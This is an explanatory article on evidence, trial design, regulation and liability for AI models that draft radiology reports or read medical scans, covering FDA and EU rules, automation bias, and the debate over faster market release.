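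For medical images, that argument's condition does not yet generally hold. Human experts outscored every model on Radiology's Last Exam 2.0. The condition also fails for at least one narrow tool in use. Radiologists at Northwell, a US hospital group, disagreed with software for detecting blood clots in the lungs on about 2% of scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. The software was right in 23% of those disagreements, so letting it decide would have turned many correct diagnoses into wrong ones. However, the radiologists had already seen the software's output, so automation bias could explain some of the 98% agreement.

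### Better ways to check

A hospital can avoid anchoring by having the radiologist report first. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes software that compared finished CT reports with AI results. It called for a second look only if the radiologist had reported nothing, the AI had found something and nobody had opened the AI's result. It flagged 46 of more than 111,000 scans, and 26 of those had real missed findings, so staff had very few false alarms to deal with. But hospitals want drafts mainly to save dictation time, and this order saves none. It also can't catch a finding that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

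Warnings attached to individual answers may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers randomised 72 physicians who worked on six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious errors, planted by the researchers. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of each piece of advice, and this group reasoned significantly better. The researchers gave both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

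The coloured ratings came from the average judgement of three other language models. This method would fail when the models make the same mistake, and Wind and colleagues found that the groups of three they tested sometimes did. A green rating on a wrong answer could make a doctor less careful than no rating would.

### A trial that would isolate the effect of the draft

To measure the effect of AI drafts, researchers need to assign them to cases at random, without letting radiologists choose. The same radiologists should read cases with and without drafts. Cases without an AI draft should start from an ordinary template, as in the study by Acosta and colleagues, because pre-written text saves time even without AI. In a third group, radiologists could see the draft only after recording their own findings, which would show how much of any harm comes from seeing the draft first. Researchers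 are increasingly studying such questions in trials. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomised 70 clinicians to study how AI fits into the diagnostic process, as well as whether its suggestions are useful.

The researchers should then analyse every case in its assigned group, including those where the radiologist deleted the whole draft. Otherwise the results would leave out drafts that worked badly. The reference standard should come from experts who have seen neither the draft nor the signed report, or from later tests such as CT. A reviewer who reads the report first can miss the same finding its author missed.

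The main result should be the rate of clinically important errors, with separate figures for omissions and false findings, and for cases where the draft was right and where it was wrong. To detect a difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. For the rates that Aidoc reports on chest X-rays, 3.3% and 4.8%, that is about 2,700 per group, and for CT it is about 1,300. The number would be somewhat higher in practice, because cases that the same radiologist reads are not independent. Even so, a randomised trial could have tested Aidoc's result with far fewer than 20,000 cases. Rarer harms need much larger trials. Detecting a rise in dangerous errors from 1 to 2 per 1,000 reports would take about 23,500 cases in each group.

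Researchers cannot plant errors in a trial on live patients, so they also need reader studies on stored cases to measure how often radiologists correct a dangerous draft. The radiologists should not know how many errors to expect, because people who are looking for mistakes find more of them.

### From one validated tool to a general chatbot

The Northwestern results apply to one model, with fixed inputs, used by qualified radiologists who had the full images and earlier scans. They are not evidence about another hospital's drafting tool, and even less about a general chatbot. A newer chatbot might well outperform the small Northwestern model on many X-rays, but nobody can infer its accuracy, or its effect on the clinicians using it, from a study of different software.

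Junior radiologists made gains with Janus-Pro-CXR, a chest X-ray version of the general model Janus Pro, but those gains do not show whether Janus Pro itself would help them. Janus Pro was one of the general models that did no better than chance when Wolf and colleagues asked about the relative position of organs.

Products with the same purpose vary just as much. Seugling summarises a study that tested ten consumer apps for detecting skin cancer on photographs of 193 biopsied lesions. Sensitivity for cancers and precancerous growths ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to 80%, and no app reached both 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A good result for one app would therefore have been a poor guide to the others, though the apps may have changed since the tests ended in February 2025.

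The person checking the AI's answer may also have less training than a radiologist. Inexperienced radiologists, who had at least some training in reading the images, rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot usually has no such training, and a family doctor may have little, so neither can check the answer as the radiologists at Northwestern did.

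## What regulators require and what falls outside their rules

Whether medical-device law covers a product depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company that sells a VLM for drafting chest X-ray reports therefore needs authorisation from the FDA. Another company could offer the same VLM as a general assistant without authorisation, even though some of its users will upload chest X-rays.

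Under FDA regulations, the label, advertising, statements by company representatives and the design of the product all count as evidence of intended use. EU law also takes promotional material into account. A notice such as "not for medical use" would therefore give little protection to a company whose advertisements show its chatbot finding a fracture.

Regulators also authorise individual products rather than the models inside them. If a start-up obtains authorisation for a fracture detector built on MedGemma, that authorisation does not cover anyone else's product built on the same model.

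### Routes to the US market

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its product has the same intended use as a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. It usually doesn't have to show that the product improves patient outcomes. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

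De Novo classification is for new types of device that have low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. The FDA judges each device on its own evidence. If it authorises the device, it also sets "special controls", which are requirements, such as testing and labelling, that every later device of that type must meet. Later devices can then go through 510(k), with the first device as their predicate. Clairity Breast, which predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, received De Novo authorisation on May 30, 2025, according to the training company AI CERTs. Devices with the highest risk need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

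A tool that drafts whole reports from images has no obvious predicate, so the first one may well need a De Novo decision. The special controls set in that decision would then become the minimum standard for every competitor.

A company normally needs a new clearance to update a device in any way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified future changes along with the device, so that those changes don't need a new clearance. The company has to describe the changes, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their risks. For a pneumothorax detector, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that sensitivity on a private test set stays above 90% and specificity does not fall.

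The company could not use the same plan to turn the detector into a general report writer, because that would change the intended use. A plan also cannot cover changes that the company does not know about, which is a serious problem for a product built on a commercial model whose owner updates it without notice.

### Software that analyses images

In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), first issued on January 6 and reissued with small corrections on January 29, explains which of these products fall outside device law. A product has to meet all four conditions that Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act:

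1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

A VLM that reads scans fails the first condition, regardless of who checks its answer. The FDA defines medical images broadly, including pathology slides, skin photographs, and pictures taken for some other reason if the software analyses them for a medical purpose, such as a holiday photograph that an app examines for melanoma.

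Offering several possible diagnoses instead of one does not exempt image-analysis software from the FDA's device rules. Software that ranks treatment options from a written record can meet the conditions for falling outside those rules, but the FDA's examples of devices include software that ranks possible diagnoses from an abnormality's appearance in an image and software that distinguishes the two main kinds of stroke on a scan.

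The table shows how the rules would apply to six products built on one model.

| What the product does | Likely position under US device law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts findings from an X-ray for a radiologist | Device | It analyses an image |
| Turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, for the radiologist to finalise | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if the other conditions are met | It works from text |
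| Lists treatment options for a diagnosis in the patient's record | Outside device law if the doctor can review the basis | It meets all four conditions |
| Uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether a stroke patient needs an urgent transfer | Device | The doctor has too little time to review the basis |
| Tells patients what their X-rays show | Device | It analyses an image and advises patients |
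| Answers general questions, with no medical purpose in its design or marketing | Usually outside device law | Its maker does not intend it for diagnosis |

The stroke example shows that the FDA regulates some text-only software too. The agency cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse in emergencies. It distinguishes between following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Draft reports can cause both kinds of error.

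In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, doubts that the guidance will have much effect on traditional radiology AI, because software that analyses images directly is still a device. He sees more room for language models that work from text. The first condition is in the statute, so the FDA could not exempt image analysis just by rewriting its non-binding guidance.

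Some evidence supports drawing the regulatory line at image analysis. In the ABRA tests on breast scans, three models did much better when given the correct findings than when they had to get them from the scans. The line still leaves a gap, because a text-only product will produce a confident summary from wrong findings as easily as from right ones. A hospital that connects an image-reading product to a text-only one therefore needs to test the two together.

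### Breakthrough designation and draft reports

Three companies hold breakthrough designations for software that drafts reports from images.

| Product | Announced | What the company has disclosed about its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita Chest X-Ray | March 2026 | A first assessment of the X-ray and a report for a radiologist to finalise |
| Aidoc First Read | June 2026 | A broad chest X-ray product, with the designation granted for four life-threatening findings |
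| Harrison.ai's drafting software | November 2026 | Drafts from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history |

A designation does not allow a company to sell its device. To grant one, the FDA needs only a reasonable expectation that the device could improve the diagnosis or treatment of a serious condition, not proof that it does. The company then gets more frequent advice, priority review and, where suitable, a more flexible trial design. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that development cycles now take weeks instead of months. The FDA does not usually explain why a product qualified, so a hospital cannot learn much about the evidence from the designation.

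The designation can also cover only part of what a product does. First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly, but Aidoc (2026) disclosed in a footnote to its announcement that the designation covers four findings. A buyer who reads only the headline could easily assume that the FDA had looked favourably on all of the software's output.

According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. The programme had nearly 1,300 products in June, so about 200 have been authorised. Many of the other 84% are recent or still in development, so they should not all be counted as FDA rejections. Harrison.ai has obtained 510(k) clearance for two of its four designated products.

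In a pilot study described in the same release, drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test on 14 important findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. This result is promising, but it does not show how many false findings the drafts contained or whether radiologists would have accepted the correct ones.

No system that drafts reports appears to have received FDA authorisation by early December 2026. Palmer found none in June, and Aidoc's and Harrison.ai's products were still investigational in November.

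The FDA has, however, cleared a product built on similar technology. In September 2026, it granted 510(k) clearance to a chest X-ray detector from DeepHealth, part of the imaging company RadNet. The detector is based on a foundation model, a large model trained broadly enough to support many tasks. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it marks suspected abnormalities in four categories: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the middle of the chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs, such as pneumothorax.

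Testing four categories is feasible, because measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 138 positive cases per category, or 552 in all. A drafting tool that can report 1,000 different findings would need 138,000 positive cases, and some of those findings are too rare for anyone to collect 138 examples. DeepHealth hopes to add more features using the same model, but the clearance covers only what the product does now.

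### The European Union

A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the EU. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the manufacturer's evidence. A VLM that proposes cancer diagnoses would therefore need this outside assessment.

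The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. They must also test its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and monitor it after sale. According to the law firm DLA Piper, these duties apply in addition to those under the MDR.

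The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which is now in force, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. There are two new dates, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out:

- December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

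The AI Act's deadline for medical devices is August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A few products might have to meet the earlier deadline of December 2027. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, written before the final text, notes that some devices may also count as stand-alone systems. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients in that category, so the maker of a VLM that sorts emergency scans should get legal advice well before the earlier date.

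The MDR applies now, but the delay postpones some other duties that matter for VLMs, such as the explicit rules on training data and logging. Products on sale before the deadline will generally be exempt from the new duties until their makers change the design significantly. That could tempt companies to release products early and update them little, which would be bad for patients if newer versions were safer.

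Manufacturers wanted more than a delay, and their trade association, MedTech Europe, had asked lawmakers to put the AI requirements into the device regulations so that companies would follow a single process. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it objects that industrial AI got an exemption while medical devices did not. A single process could plausibly reduce paperwork without lowering the standard, but only if the device regulations adopted all of the AI Act's requirements.

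### Normal mammograms without a radiologist

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced an EU class IIb certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a clinician. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, writes that at least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. The certification covers only organised screening programmes, so it does not allow the software to clear a woman who has found a lump.

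The claim to be first applies only to breast screening, because in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a class IIb CE mark for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

Vara's best-known study, PRAIM, does not directly support the new use because, as Constantin points out, it tested a different mode from the one that Vara can now sell. Vara reports that the study included 460,000 women at 12 German screening centres and found a higher cancer detection rate with AI. The company used it to obtain an earlier certification for the software as an independent second reader. European programmes normally have two people read each mammogram, so in that role the software still worked alongside a radiologist.

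Evidence is missing on cancers in the mammograms that nobody reads. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer, and the software closes 50,000 of the mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. If 10 of those 50,000 women have cancer, the software is right in 99.98% of the cases it closes but misses 1 in 60 of the women with cancer. Two radiologists might also have missed some of these 10. A study of this use would need to measure how many they would have caught, and whether the time saved helped them find more cancers in the mammograms they did read.

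Vara relies heavily on monitoring to control this risk. Its system sets the threshold for "clearly normal" separately at each site and tracks daily performance and changes in mammography equipment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The company cites seven years of monitoring data. Monitoring can detect a sudden change quickly, but a cancer in a closed case may not be found until symptoms appear or the woman returns for her next screening.

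None of this sets a precedent for the unsupervised use of VLMs in general. Vara's certificate covers one decision about one kind of image, in a group where the company estimates that about 97% of mammograms are normal.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under rules from 2002 that derive from older EU law. Companies can sell devices there with either a CE mark or the British UKCA mark, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Since 2024, the MHRA has run AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test difficult products together. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

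Australia's rules for software that analyses medical images resemble those of the United States. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, but not software that directly analyses a medical image. A developer could not avoid device law in either country by having a doctor approve the output of an image-reading VLM.

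### General chatbots that read scans

Chatbot makers usually exclude diagnosis from the stated uses of their products. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. When the company introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Google tells users in its generative AI terms not to rely on the technology for medical advice.

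In October 2024, Elon Musk invited users of X to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. A regulator could use such an invitation as evidence of intended medical use, regardless of the terms of service, though it is uncertain whether one post would be enough.

Regulators have a clear position on products sold for this purpose, but a much less clear one on general chatbots. The FDA treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device, and the American College of Radiology reads the January guidance as covering online AI services that interpret medical images for consumers. In a 2023 statement on language models, the MHRA considered a general-purpose model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer does not claim it can be used for medical purposes. Models adapted for or directed towards medical purposes probably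 do qualify.

The main disagreement is over whether foreseeable medical use alone should make software a medical device. Chatbot makers know that people upload scans, and a wrong answer can harm a patient whether or not the maker advertised the feature, which is a strong reason to regulate chatbots. However, the same test could also cover search engines and video-call programs, which patients and doctors use for medical purposes. A narrower rule could apply only when a product gives a diagnosis from a scan. Makers could then either validate that function or have the chatbot explain medical terms without interpreting the image.

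Other laws cover some of the gap. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation, among other duties, with further duties for makers of the most capable models. None of these duties requires makers to measure accuracy on medical scans. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional when it does not, but this rule does not require the advice to be accurate.

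The FDA regulates the companies that make medical devices and generally leaves medical practice to state licensing boards and the courts. A doctor may therefore be free to consult a general-purpose chatbot about a scan, subject to privacy law and the hospital's rules, but remains responsible for the diagnosis.

### Who may be liable

Liability rules differ between countries and US states, and courts have decided few cases about diagnostic AI. In general, an injured patient could sue the clinician, the hospital, the software's maker, or several of them at once.

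A radiologist who signs a report drafted by AI is responsible for it. The usual legal test is whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have made the same mistake, so a court is unlikely to excuse a radiologist for trusting the draft. Rejecting correct AI advice could also count against a radiologist in court, which may explain why two radiologists in the aneurysm study felt compelled to follow up markings they doubted.

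Hospitals can be liable for their employees' mistakes and for their own choices about equipment. If a company sells a drafting tool for adult patients and a hospital uses it on children, a child's family would have a stronger claim against the hospital, and the maker could argue that it never intended that use. The hospital's position would also be weak if it had ignored poor results from its own monitoring.

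Patients can sue the maker over a defective design or inadequate warnings. In the United States, FDA authorisation only partly protects the maker from these suits. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims over a 510(k)-cleared device, partly because 510(k) review focuses more on equivalence to an existing device than on safety. The maker of a 510(k)-cleared VLM could therefore still have to defend its design in court.

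A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not negligence. Courts can presume some of these elements when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude this liability, which matters for chatbots.

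In the United States, the effect of chatbot terms is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but the case concerned a teenager's suicide and ended in a settlement, so it offers limited guidance on a misread scan. A chatbot maker would probably argue that the patient ignored a clear warning and that a doctor, if consulted, would have corrected the error.

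Either side may find it hard to prove what happened, because a model's answers can vary between runs and the maker may have replaced the model by the time a claim begins. Hospitals should therefore record the model version, the images, the full prompt and the original draft alongside the signed report. Patients who relied on a chatbot should save the conversation.

### The argument over earlier release

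Companies that want faster authorisation point to patients waiting for results. Aidoc cites research by the Neiman Health Policy Institute, which found that the time to interpret outpatient scans in the United States more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. In emergency departments, waiting for a CT result can add up to 150 minutes to a patient's stay. Harrison.ai cites a later finding from the institute that interpretation times for Medicare outpatients roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, along with research linking longer shifts and heavier workloads to more errors. Both companies sell products that they expect to help, but the delays are a real problem.

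Even a modest time saving could shorten a queue considerably. In a simple model with one reader and random arrivals, the average wait before reading starts is

wait = λ ÷ [μ(μ − λ)],

where λ is the number of scans that arrive per day and μ is the number the reader can handle. With 95 arrivals and a capacity of 100, the wait is 0.19 days, or about 4.6 hours. The 15.5% time saving at Northwestern would raise the capacity to about 118 and cut the wait to about 50 minutes. Real departments have several readers and put urgent scans first, and a practice might use the saved time to take on more scans, in which case patients would wait as long as before.

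In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let companies skip 510(k) review for some radiology AI if they already held a clearance for a similar device. In return, the companies would monitor their products, disclose more information and train users. Harrison.ai called existing policies "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

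Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the plan. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the plan would let entirely new products into clinics without review, including ones with new designs and new data sources. RSNA also noted that prospective clinical trials remain fairly rare for AI devices. Radiologists who responded to the ACR's request for views consistently put patient safety first, though they expected most manufacturers to act in good faith.

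The FDA refused the exemption request on April 1, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after release among the FDA's reasons. The agency's most specific evidence was that it had put every 510(k) application for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold over several years. In each case, this was partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had an authorised product, Carey reports.

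That is good evidence that having one clearance doesn't mean a company will test its next product properly. It is weaker evidence that the products would have harmed patients, because the FDA also uses holds to ask for missing information.

The agency also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice a faulty product. If software marks a harmless spot on a mammogram as suspicious, the radiologist often can't tell that the software is wrong without a biopsy. Errors in draft reports can be just as hard to notice, especially omissions. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, and can still invent findings. She also worries that radiologists will dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre drafts.

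Hospitals can already use draft reports in approved research studies, so the choice is how to use the study period. A randomised trial would need about 47,000 cases to detect a rise in dangerous errors from 1 to 2 per 1,000 reports. Ten hospitals that each take 200 chest X-rays a day could supply that many in 24 days. Having independent experts check all the reports would take much longer and cost far more, and the trial would also need time to follow patients for missed disease. Even so, a company whose software already runs in many hospitals could collect much of the evidence within months if it assigned the drafts at random.
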